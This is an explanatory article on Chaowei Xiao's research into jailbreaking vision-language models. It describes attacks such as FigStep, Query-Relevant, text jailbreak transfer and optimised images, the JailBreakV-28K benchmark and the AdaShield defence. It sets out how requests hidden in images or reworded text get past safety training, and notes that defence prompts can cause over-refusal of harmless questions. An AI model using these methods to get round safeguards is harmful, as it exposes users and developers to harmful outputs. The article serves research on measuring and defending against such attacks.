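# Chaowei Xiao's research on jailbreaking and safety of multimodal large language models

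## Why an image input can weaken a language model's safety training

Chaowei Xiao is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems fail under attack and how to protect them. He is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, where he moved after two years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and a faculty researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Much of his earlier work dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network misread them. Innovators Under 35's profile *Bo Li* describes an experiment in which a team including Li and Xiao put small black-and-white stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern designed to make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a 45 mph speed limit. His recent interests include agents that operate a computer for their user. Since 2024 he and his co-authors have also worked on vision-language models, which are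 language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. They have studied how attackers get these models to answer harmful requests and how to prevent it.

### How the models work and how attackers approach them

Most multimodal large language models (MLLMs) have the three-part design that *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. A connecting layer converts those vectors into the form the language component uses for words. The language component, usually an existing text-only model, then processes the converted picture and the typed text together and writes the answer.

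Developers of multimodal models differ in which parts they train. The makers of LLaVA, an open model that appears in much of this research, left the image encoder unchanged and trained the connecting layer and the language component. The makers of MiniGPT-4 trained only the connecting layer.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Gong and colleagues define it by comparison. If q is a forbidden request, M the model and J a way of rewriting requests, then J is a jailbreak when

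Pr[M(J(q)) serves the request's purpose] > Pr[M(q) serves the request's purpose].

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack inputs judged to have produced a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. The rate also depends heavily on how many tries each attack gets. Gong and colleagues read 66,000 answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if any one of five tries worked. Of the three models they examined more closely, two had rates of no more than about 60% with one try, but all three passed 80% with three tries.

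Attacks on vision-language models fall into three families. In a perturbation-based attack, an optimisation process makes many small changes to an image's pixels until the model misbehaves, though a person sees nothing harmful in the picture. The same method could make a model describe a teapot when shown a photograph that any viewer would recognise as a cat. A structure-based attack puts the harmful content into the image as readable text or recognisable objects and pairs it with a harmless-looking text prompt. An innocent version would be a picture of the words "capital of France" with a typed request to answer the question in the picture. In a text transfer attack, the attacker sends a vision-language model some image along with a jailbreak written for text-only models, such as a request wrapped in a long role-play story. Xiao and co-authors later found that these jailbreaks succeed largely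 regardless of the image.

Two structure-based attacks recur throughout Xiao's work on defences. FigStep writes the forbidden request into an image as text and sends it with a neutral typed instruction. Query-Relevant, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), moves the key phrase of a harmful question into an image as a generated picture, written words or both. Both attacks require only the ability to send the model queries, whereas perturbation-based attacks normally start from a model whose internal values the attacker can read.

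### The attack-surface argument

Security researchers call the set of points at which an attacker can reach a system its attack surface. The argument that images enlarge it runs as follows:

1. Developers carried out safety training mostly on text.
2. They trained the image encoder and the connecting layer without it, so these parts learned to pass on what a picture means and never learned which meanings should lead to a refusal.
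3. Harmful content in a picture reaches the same language component as typed text does.
4. A model may therefore answer a request in an image that it would refuse as text.

Two defence papers that Xiao co-wrote open with versions of this argument. In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues write that the parts of these models are "not safely aligned as a whole", a phrase that goes back to Gong and colleagues. They conclude that a defence has to begin by making the model inspect the image. They focus on structure-based attacks because existing countermeasures remove small pixel changes from a picture but leave readable words intact. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, which presents the SmoothVLM defence, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat an image as a "visual prompt" to the language component and write that adding it "enlarges the attack surface".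 They study attacks that use optimised pixels confined to a patch of the picture. The two papers apply the same reasoning to quite different attacks, so the evidence for each attack needs separate treatment.

The early evidence for structure-based attacks is strong, though the headline average overstates it. Gong and colleagues asked six open models 500 harmful questions, first as plain text and then through FigStep.

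| Model | Language component | Success as plain text | Success with FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |

The average rises from 44.8% to 82.5%. CogVLM scored low on plain text because it mostly failed to understand questions without a picture, not because its safety training was good. It often replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the average rises from 52% to 82%. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B hardly changes because it already answered most harmful questions in plain text and had little safety training for an image to bypass.

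MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat is the most informative case because it helps to rule out the explanation that further training, rather than the image input, weakened the language model's safety training. Further training can have that effect, and LLaVA's language model was trained further. MiniGPT-4's language model was left unchanged, so Llama-2-Chat kept its strict safety training, but it still answered when the request arrived in a picture.

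Gong and colleagues also ran a control on a sample of 50 questions, typing all the words that FigStep would have split between image and text. With this model, the typed version succeeded on 30% of questions, compared with 90% for the image version. With the larger LLaVA, the figures were 60% and 92%. In both models' internal representations, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when presented as images. This is roughly what one would expect if the connecting layer conveys a question's meaning but not whatever the language component uses to recognise a forbidden request.

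The effect depends on the picture. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues found that requests about illegal activity succeeded 5% of the time as text, 23% with a generated picture of the key phrase and 79% with the phrase written in the image. Across all 13 categories, the rates were 41%, 45% and 72%. (The text-only rate is high largely because the models answered nearly everything in categories such as financial advice.) Their explanation is that an image related to the request activates the poorly trained connecting layer, while an unrelated one leaves the language component to determine the response. But the generated pictures were also related to the request and added only four percentage points on average, so readable words seem to matter much more than relatedness.

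These models are now old, but newer ones show the same basic contrast. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V on 313 harmful requests. Plain requests rarely succeeded on most of these models, with or without an unrelated picture, and attack images raised the success rate substantially. It is less clear why. When the researchers shuffled generated pictures among the requests so that they no longer matched, success on Qwen3-VL fell by 12 percentage points, and the other models showed no clear effect. Even the Qwen3-VL result is modest, because automated judges disagreed by about ten points on the same answers.

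### Safety training on images since 2024

Developers of open models in 2023 generally left images out of safety training, but this part of the explanation is the most likely to be out of date. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft trained Phi-3.5-Vision, a small vision-language model, on both text-only safety data and in-house data combining text with images, and its results improved on all three image safety tests Microsoft used. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes testing its successor, Phi-4-Multimodal, with pairs of images and prompts designed to draw harmful answers. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists the image data used in safety training, including a collection of hateful memes and VLGuard, a public set of safety examples with pictures.

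The premise is therefore no longer true of the field as a whole, although three reports from one company are not enough to establish how common the practice has become. The training has not closed the gap entirely, either. In Microsoft's automated safety evaluation, the 2026 model scored 1.4% on text inputs and 4.5% on image inputs. If these are failure rates, as their size suggests, image inputs were still about three times as likely as text inputs to cause a failure, though both rates were low.

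Xiao and co-authors adjusted their position accordingly in *PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that safety training with images exists but criticizes its quality. They argue that models trained to give stock refusals learn surface patterns and therefore miss disguised requests and refuse harmless ones. The paper separates three cases: harmful text, a harmful image, and text and an image that are harmless alone but harmful together. A model with thorough safety training on text and on images could still fail in the third case, because neither input alone would call for a refusal. PRISM therefore trains the model to examine the text, describe the image and reason about the two together before it answers. Cruder training can greatly reduce a model's general ability. On one test of that ability, Qwen2-VL scored 48.9 after PRISM's training and 17.7 after training on VLGuard.

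A similar gap exists in models' outputs. Some vision-language models can mark a point or draw a box on a picture, which a robot or another program can then act on. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests both as questions about an image and as instructions to point at something in it. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for pointing, depending on the subject. Further training with examples of refusing to point raised refusals by 77 to 95 points on two of the benchmarks, and by 64 to 85 points on a subject left out of the training. This supports a broader version of the original premise, that safety training works for the forms of request it includes but carries over unreliably to others. It also means that developers can repair a particular gap once they know of it.

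### Optimised images and models they were not made for

An attacker usually needs access to a model's internals to compute the image for a perturbation-based attack. If the image works only on that model, the attack is a much smaller threat to companies that keep their models' internals private.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested on more than 40 open models whether an image optimised to jailbreak one model also works on others. The image always worked on the model it was made for within 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language component had received safety training. It had little or no effect on other models, even when they shared an image encoder or a language component with the first. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.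 The exceptions were models built from identical parts with overlapping training data. Between these, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked directly. An image optimised against eight models this similar to a target worked on the target nearly as well as a direct attack.

The researchers suspect that attack images are hard to transfer between models because so many images are possible. A picture of the size they used can take about 10 to the power of two million values, against roughly 10 to the power of 100 for the short strings of text that do transfer. So many pictures break a given model that there is little reason to expect the one optimisation finds to break another. The researchers added that their failure to find a transferable image attack did not prove that none exists.

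Two years later, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a jailbreak image that transfers to other models. They optimised a single image on one open model and tested it on five others. The average success rate was 71% with the image and 41% with no attack, on a version of Gong and colleagues' question set that leaves out the legal, financial and health topics.

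Part of the effect comes from the wording that accompanies the image. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, the wording alone succeeded 91% of the time with LLaVA-1.6, and adding the image raised that by less than two percentage points. The results for Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V are better evidence of the image's own effect, because the wording alone succeeded at most 10% of the time and adding the image raised the rate to between 30% and 72%.

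The attack transferred less well to commercial models. On a milder set of requests, the average for GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20% to 32%. All three are small, older models, and Cui and colleagues did not test the attack on any company's largest model. Among open models, they found that the attack was generally less effective against larger targets and more effective when they used a larger model to make the image.

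## The JailBreakV-28K test of text jailbreaks on vision-language models

Early research on attacking vision-language models concentrated on images because image input was new. But these models also accept text, and attackers had already developed many jailbreaks for text-only models. In *JailBreakV-28K* (2024), Luo, Ma, Xiao and colleagues tested whether those jailbreaks also work on vision-language models. If they do, a developer who makes the image input perfectly safe must still defend against text jailbreaks.

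### How the benchmark works

The team first assembled RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 harmful queries in 16 categories. They based the categories on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta's Llama 2 and on the labels in earlier datasets. The categories range from plainly dangerous ones, such as malware and violence, to milder ones, such as health consultation, political sensitivity and unlicensed legal or financial advice. Five of the eight sources of queries are existing datasets. For the other three, the team wrote or revised queries by hand, reworded them with a GPT model, or generated them with one.

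Language models tend to repeat themselves when generating long lists, so the team filtered the generated queries for similarity. A sentence encoder turned each query into a vector, and the researchers compared vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The team discarded generated queries that were too similar to ones already in the set, and stopped when hardly any new ones passed. The average similarity in RedTeam-2K is 0.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.33 in seven earlier sets, so RedTeam-2K contains fewer rewordings of the same request.

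The researchers then turned the queries into three kinds of text jailbreaks. Template attacks add text around the unchanged query, either a prompt people had shared online or a string found by automated search. Persuasion attacks reword the query using one of 40 persuasion techniques. Logic attacks disguise the query through indirect wording or reasoning, a method from an earlier paper that Xiao co-wrote. The team made 89,940 jailbreaks, tried them on eight text-only models and kept the 5,000 that worked most widely.

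JailBreakV-28K pairs each of its 5,000 text jailbreak prompts with four images: a blank one, random noise, a natural photograph and a picture from an image generator. This gives 20,000 text transfer attacks. The remaining 8,000 cases are structure-based attacks made with FigStep and the three versions of Query-Relevant.

The judge is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The team rewrote Llama Guard's list of unsafe categories to match their own 16.

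### Results on ten open models

Luo and colleagues tested ten open vision-language models. They also gave the 5,000 text jailbreaks, without images, to the language models on which the vision-language models were built. In the table, the rates for text jailbreaks with an image are averages over the four image types, and the rates for structure-based attacks are averages over FigStep and the three versions of Query-Relevant.

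| Vision-language model | Language component | Text jailbreaks, component alone | Text jailbreaks with an image | Structure-based attacks | All 28,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 61.4% | 10.4% | 46.8% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 29.1% | 18.1% | 26.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | 65.6% | 11.6% | 50.1% |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | 55.5% | 19.3% | 45.2% |
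| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | LLaMA-7B | 80.5% | 68.1% | 9.2% | 51.2% |
| OmniLMM-12B | Zephyr-7B | 74.8% | 75.3% | 15.2% | 58.1% |
| InfiMM-Zephyr | Zephyr-7B | 74.8% | 70.8% | 8.2% | 52.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL | InternLM2-7B | 59.7% | 50.5% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
| Bunny-v1 | phi-2 | 50.6% | 47.6% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B | 38.6% | 41.2% | 14.7% | 33.7% |

Text jailbreaks often worked on the vision-language models, and they did far better than structure-based attacks on every model tested. Across all cases, 44% of attacks succeeded. The highest success rate for a structure-based attack was 30%, for Query-Relevant with both a picture and written words on Qwen-VL-Chat.

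The paper contains some errors, though none overturns this result. It gives the average for text transfer attacks as 50.5%, but its detailed results average 56.5%, and only the higher figure is consistent with the 44% total. The lower figure is the average for InternLM-XComposer2-VL alone. The leaderboard on the project page by Luo and colleagues differs from the paper on the transfer rates of five models. For example, it lists 46.8% for InstructBLIP 7B, which is too high to fit that model's total of 26%.

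The results by category also contain a mistake. OmniLMM-12B and Bunny-v1 have identical rates in all 16 categories, although their overall rates are 20 points apart. The numbers fit Bunny's overall rate, so the OmniLMM row is probably wrong. One bad row in ten is unlikely to change the team's conclusion that the models were weakest on malware, where 58% of attacks succeeded, and economic harm, where 53% did.

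The result for health consultation is harder to believe. Only about 1% of those attacks succeeded, although open models of this period readily answered requests for advice in other tests. Llama Guard probably did not count most medical advice as harmful, in which case the low rate is weak evidence that the models refused.

### Text attacks compared with image attacks

Luo and colleagues concluded that text jailbreaks are more effective than image-based ones. Their experiment cannot establish this because they selected the text jailbreaks for success, discarding about 85,000 before the comparison, but did not select the image attacks this way. A fair test would apply every method to the same queries and keep all the results, or select the best cases from each method in the same way.

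The selection is realistic in one respect, because attackers also reuse jailbreaks that have worked before, and one that works on several text-only models is easy to copy. The high rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of what someone with a good collection of prompts could have done to these models in 2024, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the text or the image input is weaker.

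The image attacks also did much worse in JailBreakV-28K than in the papers that introduced them. Gong and colleagues reported a success rate of 84% for FigStep on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, and Luo and colleagues found 8%. Gong and colleagues allowed five tries per question, but that explains only part of the gap. If 8% of single tries succeed on average, five independent tries can raise the rate to about 35% at most. The rest must come from differences in the questions, the settings or the judging, which Gong and colleagues did by reading the answers themselves and the benchmark does with Llama Guard. Such a large difference for the same attack on the same model makes any ranking of attack types from a single benchmark doubtful.

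### How much of the weakness comes from the language component

The second conclusion was that vision-language models inherit the vulnerabilities of their language components. The best evidence comes from the two models built on Zephyr-7B. Zephyr was not one of the eight models the team used to select the jailbreaks, so the selection did not favour prompts that work on it in particular. The jailbreaks succeeded 75% of the time on Zephyr alone and 71% and 75% on the two vision-language models. The rates for Bunny and Qwen-VL-Chat are also within three percentage points of those for their language components, though the Qwen comparison is looser because the team tested Qwen1.5, a later release than the Qwen-7B inside Qwen-VL-Chat.

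The models built on Vicuna fit the conclusion less well. Vicuna-7B answered 93% of the jailbreaks by itself, while LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 61% and InstructBLIP 7B only 29%. Prompt selection may explain part of the drop. Vicuna-7B was one of the eight models used to choose prompts that worked, so its success rate on those prompts will be too high. But this cannot explain why LLaVA's rate is about twice InstructBLIP's, since both are listed as using Vicuna-7B and received the same prompts. Vicuna-13B was not used in the selection, and the rates for the models built on it are still 18 and 28 points lower than its own.

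Something in how developers connect and train the parts must therefore matter as well, though it need not make a model safer. Llama Guard counts both refusals and muddled answers as failed attacks, so a model that follows long prompts badly can look well protected. The results do not separate these explanations. They do support the narrower claim that adding an image input does not remove a language model's weakness to text jailbreaks, and that the language component's own attack success rate does not reliably predict how much of that weakness will remain.

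### When the image matters

The team's third conclusion was that text jailbreaks work regardless of the image. Averaged over the ten models, they succeeded 54% of the time with natural photographs, 57% with noise or a blank image, and 58% with generated pictures.

However, the averages mostly reflect template attacks. The overall rates are so close to the template rates that templates must make up more than nine-tenths of the 5,000 prompts, leaving too few persuasion and logic prompts to affect the total much. Success rates for persuasion attacks varied more with the type of image, averaging from 29% with natural photographs to 37% with generated pictures. On InstructBLIP 7B, they rose from 33% with photographs to 54% with noise.

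The selection of prompts also limits this conclusion, because every prompt in the test had already worked on text-only models and the image could add little. For plain harmful requests that a model might otherwise refuse, the picture can make a difference. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a test on LLaVA-1.5 7B that used five generated pictures for each harmful prompt. The researchers ranked the pictures by how closely they matched the prompt's meaning, and closer matches had a higher success rate. The prompts were the same at every rank, so the pictures must have caused the difference. However, LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and when Chen and colleagues shuffled pictures among requests, they found a clear effect on only one of the newer models they tested.

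Both results can be true, because a text attack that already overcomes the safety training does not depend on the image, while a weaker request may succeed or fail depending on the image paired with it. The JailBreakV-28K result is therefore not a reason for developers to ignore images.

### Reception and the problem of harm visible in the text

The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in July 2024, according to Xiao's research group, the SaFo Lab. In 2025 the benchmark won one of five second prizes, worth $20,000 each, in a competition for new ways to measure AI risks. The judges chose eight winners from nearly one hundred submissions, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that announced them.

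Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, raised the most serious objection. They argue that widely used tests of multimodal safety, including JailBreakV-28K, reveal the harm in the typed text. A model can then pass by reading the text and ignoring the picture. They define the problem with a judge J that labels an input as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe pair of text T and image I, the harm is visible in the text when

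J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe.

To measure how often this happens, they gave a newer version of Llama Guard the plain queries from a small subset of the benchmark. It labelled 65.36% of the pairs unsafe, and 65.00% were also unsafe from the text alone. The gap was also below one percentage point in three other benchmarks, including Gong and colleagues' question set. RedTeam-2K has a separate weakness, since Llama Guard did not label about a third of these supposedly harmful inputs unsafe.

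Hu and colleagues then trained vision-language models to refuse harmful requests, using only text examples, and tested them on the benchmark's jailbreak cases. The share of safe answers rose from 43% to 93% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 84% to 98% for Qwen2-VL 7B. The same kind of training with image-text pairs raised LLaVA's share only to 66%. A model can therefore do very well on JailBreakV-28K without learning anything about dangerous pictures. The text-only training also lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 54 to 47.

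This is a convincing criticism of how people use the benchmark. A developer who reports a low success rate on JailBreakV-28K has mainly shown that a model resists known text jailbreaks. The criticism is less damaging to the original study, which set out to test text attacks and so had to put the harmful request in the text. The success of text-only training supports the team's view that much of the problem is on the text side. Hu and colleagues measured the plain queries, so their figures do not show how much the text prompts in the 8,000 structure-based cases reveal.

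Their alternative, VLSBench, contains 2,241 pairs of pictures and typed questions, with each question harmless by itself. One pair combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". The researchers first produced a harmful question related to a picture or to a description of one. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the question so that it no longer revealed the harm, and generated pictures from the descriptions where they had no existing image. Finally, a vision-language model and human reviewers removed pairs that did not match or were harmless even together.

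On this test, training on text alone was less effective than training on images and text together, the reverse of the LLaVA comparison above. Hu and colleagues report that VLSBench was difficult for every model they tried, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 78 billion parameters. The two benchmarks measure different abilities, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Results on later models

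Success rates on JailBreakV-28K have fallen with newer models and better training. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the jailbreaks succeeded about 57% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 7B and 16% on Qwen2-VL 7B, which came out in 2024. The same queries without a jailbreak succeeded 41% of the time on LLaVA and 7% on Qwen2-VL. Most of LLaVA's failures on this benchmark therefore reflect weak safety training in general, and the jailbreaks added 16 points. On Qwen2-VL they added only nine points, but that more than doubled the success rate.

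Xiao and co-authors later used the benchmark to test their PRISM training method. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on JailbreakV-28K LLM*, a page that collects published results, lists jailbreak success rates of 66% for LLaVA-1.5 without a defence and 3% with PRISM. For Qwen2-VL, PRISM lowered the rate from 16% to 1.5%. Training on the VLGuard examples instead lowered it to 1.7% for Qwen2-VL, but only to 49% for LLaVA-1.5.

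These numbers are much more useful for comparing methods within one study than across studies. LLaVA-1.5 7B has a rate of 47% in the original paper and 57% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, who used a subset of the cases and a newer version of Llama Guard. The prompts also have not changed since 2024, so developers have had time to train against these kinds of jailbreaks, while attackers can write new ones. A low rate today is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would have been when the benchmark appeared.

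In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that FigStep, one of the benchmark's two image attacks, almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 but still worked fairly often on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Newer, more elaborate image attacks did much better on GPT-4o. One family had success rates above 80% on that model but almost always failed on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that resists the image attacks in JailBreakV-28K may therefore still be vulnerable to later ones.

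## AdaShield, a defence made of prompts

Further training can make a vision-language model resist many of these attacks, but not everyone who needs a defence can train the model. A company that uses a model through a web service can send inputs and read answers but has no access to its parameters. Even with an open model, training takes computing power and a large set of safety examples. A filter that checks finished answers avoids retraining the model but can be slow. Wang, Liu and colleagues report in *Appendix For AdaShield* that one such filter, MLLM-Protector, increased LLaVA-1.5's time per harmful query from 9.4 to 16.0 seconds.

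Xiao and co-authors therefore designed AdaShield to change only the text the model receives. It adds a defence prompt, an instruction to check the input for harmful content and respond in a set way if there is any. AdaShield-S (for "static") uses the same prompt every time, while AdaShield-A (for "adaptive") picks one from a collection. Both target structure-based attacks, and the team tested them on FigStep and Query-Relevant.

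### The fixed prompt and the four ideas behind it

The AdaShield-S prompt has four parts, each based on one idea:

1. Inspect the image for text or objects that suggest harmful activity.
2. Work step by step, considering the image first and then the image and the instruction together.
3. If the content is harmful, answer "I am sorry".
4. Otherwise, carry out the user's instruction safely and correctly.

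Wang and colleagues tested the first three ideas by comparing the prompt with altered versions of it. The table gives attack success rates on CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Defence prompt | CogVLM, Query-Relevant | LLaVA, Query-Relevant | CogVLM, FigStep | LLaVA, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.8% | 85.2% | 70.5% |
| Full AdaShield-S prompt | 16.1% | 24.4% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Short prompt to check the instruction | 52.0% | 39.6% | 16.0% | 53.6% |
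| Short prompt to check the image | 46.8% | 39.3% | 11.6% | 41.9% |
| Full prompt without the refusal phrase | 74.7% | 64.6% | 80.8% | 62.1% |
| Image step only | 41.6% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| Combined step only | 39.4% | 24.6% | 0.2% | 11.6% |

The two short prompts differ only in whether they mention the instruction or the image, so comparing them tests the first idea in isolation. Mentioning the image helped in all four cases, by 0.3 to 12 percentage points.

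The evidence for working step by step is mixed. On CogVLM, the full prompt did better than either step alone. On LLaVA, each step alone matched the full prompt under Query-Relevant and beat it under FigStep, where the image step alone cut the attack success rate to 0.2%. The full prompt has the lowest average attack success rate over the four columns, but only because of its results on CogVLM.

Removing the refusal phrase had the largest effect. On CogVLM under Query-Relevant, the attack success rate rose from 16.1% to 74.7%, close to the rate with no defence. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge in this experiment looked for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a model that declined in different words could count as jailbroken.

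To test the fourth idea, the researchers removed the sentence about harmless requests and ran MM-Vet, the test of general ability. CogVLM's score fell from 45.9 to 14.3 and LLaVA's from 35.2 to 29.8. An earlier defence prompt by Gong and colleagues, which also lacks this sentence, reduced CogVLM's score to 27.4. Models given only warnings apparently treat many ordinary questions as potentially harmful.

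### How AdaShield-A learns and chooses prompts

The fixed prompt worked less well on subjects such as health, finance and political lobbying, where a request can break a provider's rules without looking dangerous. AdaShield-A therefore uses a second language model, called the defender, to write prompts for particular subjects. The defender in the experiments was Vicuna-13B, a text-only model. It works as follows:

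1. The target model receives a sample attack together with the current defence prompt. The samples were 10% of each attack set, or 50 queries for FigStep and 156 for Query-Relevant.
2. If the answer is harmful, the defender receives the failed prompt, the answer and safety rules for the subject. It writes a new prompt and gives a reason for the change.
3. The target model tries again with the new prompt, and a keyword check decides whether it refused.
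4. The defender keeps revising the prompt after each failure.
5. The researchers test successful prompts on a small validation set and discard those that work poorly on other queries. GPT-4 rewords the rest, and rewordings that also pass join the pool. The pool stores each prompt with the attack query that produced it.

Wang and colleagues describe the cutoff in the last step inconsistently. They write that a prompt enters the pool if attacks succeed against it less often than a threshold α, which they set at 0.8. Under that rule, a higher α would be more lenient, but they also write that a higher α selects prompts that work more generally.

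When a new query arrives, AdaShield-A compares it with the stored queries using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors. It joins each query's text vector and image vector end to end and calculates the cosine similarity. If all the separate vectors have length 1, this is the average of the text similarity and the image similarity:

s = ½ [cos(text, stored text) + cos(image, stored image)].

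AdaShield-A adds the prompt stored with the most similar query, provided that s is above a threshold β. Otherwise it treats the query as harmless and adds nothing. The researchers set β at 0.7. Suppose the pool has one entry on fraud and one on malware. With invented similarity values, three new inputs might score as follows:

| New input | Similarity to fraud entry | Similarity to malware entry | Prompt added |
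|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud request in a familiar attack format | ½ (0.96 + 0.80) = 0.88 | ½ (0.96 + 0.60) = 0.78 | Fraud |
| Harmless question about a holiday photo | ½ (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.40 | ½ (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.38 | None |
| Fraud request in an unfamiliar attack format | ½ (0.55 + 0.65) = 0.60 | ½ (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.50 | None |

The last row shows the main weakness of this design, which is that an attack unlike the stored ones gets no defence prompt, not even the fixed one. Someone who knew about the defence could reword the typed text until the similarity fell below β, and Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of adaptive attack. Raising β means that fewer harmless questions get a defence prompt, but it also lets more attacks through.

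AdaShield can easily recognise familiar attack formats. FigStep always uses the same typed instruction, so the text similarity between two FigStep queries is 1, and the image similarity only has to exceed 0.4. The match may therefore depend more on the attack's format than on its subject. Wang and colleagues found that a random prompt from the pool worked nearly as well as the best match, with attack success rates at most about three points higher. The retrieval step therefore seems to matter mainly for deciding whether to add a prompt.

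The team also tested AdaShield on subjects its pool didn't cover. When the pool was built only from common crimes and other plainly harmful activities, Query-Relevant attacks on professional and political subjects succeeded 27% of the time on LLaVA, compared with 17% when it was built from all subjects. The 27% rate is still far below the undefended rate, but the test used the same attack format throughout.

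A pool built for one model was less useful on another. With prompts learned on CogVLM, FigStep succeeded on LLaVA 25.4% of the time, almost the same as with the fixed prompt. An operator who changes models would probably have to rebuild the pool.

### Results on three open models

The main experiment scored answers in two ways. The keyword rate treats an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about 40 refusal phrases. The GPT recheck uses a GPT model to judge whether the answer breaks the safety rules for its subject.

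| Model | Defence | Query-Relevant, keywords | Query-Relevant, GPT recheck | FigStep, keywords | FigStep, GPT recheck | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.8% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 36.8 |
| | AdaShield-S | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.1% | 35.6% | 35.2 |
| | AdaShield-A | 15.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 22.3% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 83.6% | 71.8% | 85.2% | 62.7% | 50.0 |
| | AdaShield-S | 16.1% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
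| | AdaShield-A | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 65.8% | 23.9% | 95.7% | 3.3% | 14.8 |
| | AdaShield-S | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| | AdaShield-A | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.9 |

Both versions greatly reduced attack success on LLaVA and CogVLM by either measure. On MiniGPT-v2, the fixed prompt stopped every attack but also cut the MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4, leaving the model almost useless. This contradicts the paper's claim that AdaShield-S does not sacrifice general ability.

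### How the choice of judge changes the success rate

AdaShield-S instructs the model to say "I am sorry", and the keyword judge counts answers containing that phrase as refusals. A model could therefore follow the instruction and be counted as refusing without being safe. Guo, Jiao and colleagues showed this in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) by instructing three models to answer every question and then add an apology. The measured success of FigStep fell almost to zero. On MM-Vet's harmless questions, the apparent refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, although the strongest of the three models still answered almost as accurately as before.

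Keyword judges make other mistakes. The AdaShield list includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", which can easily appear in a harmful answer and make it count as a failed attack. An irrelevant answer counts as a successful attack if it contains none of the listed phrases. This may explain why FigStep's success rate against undefended MiniGPT-v2 was 95.7% by keywords but 3.3% by the GPT recheck. If the recheck is right, AdaShield had little harm to prevent in this case.

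The GPT recheck is better evidence but is not fully independent. GPT judges answers against safety rules for each subject, and the defender also receives such rules when it writes prompts. Some of the learned prompts cite a rule that a safe answer must begin with "I am sorry", so the recheck may favour the same wording as the keyword list.

The best evidence that AdaShield prevents harmful answers comes from another group. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AdaShield-A on six open models, using a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. The average attack success rate fell from 25% to 0.9% for FigStep, from 22% to 2.0% for Query-Relevant and from 26% to 2.8% for Hades, another structure-based attack. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 175 queries, although the full set had 200. The other 25 were probably used to build the pool, in which case AdaShield-A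 was built using examples of each attack it was tested on.

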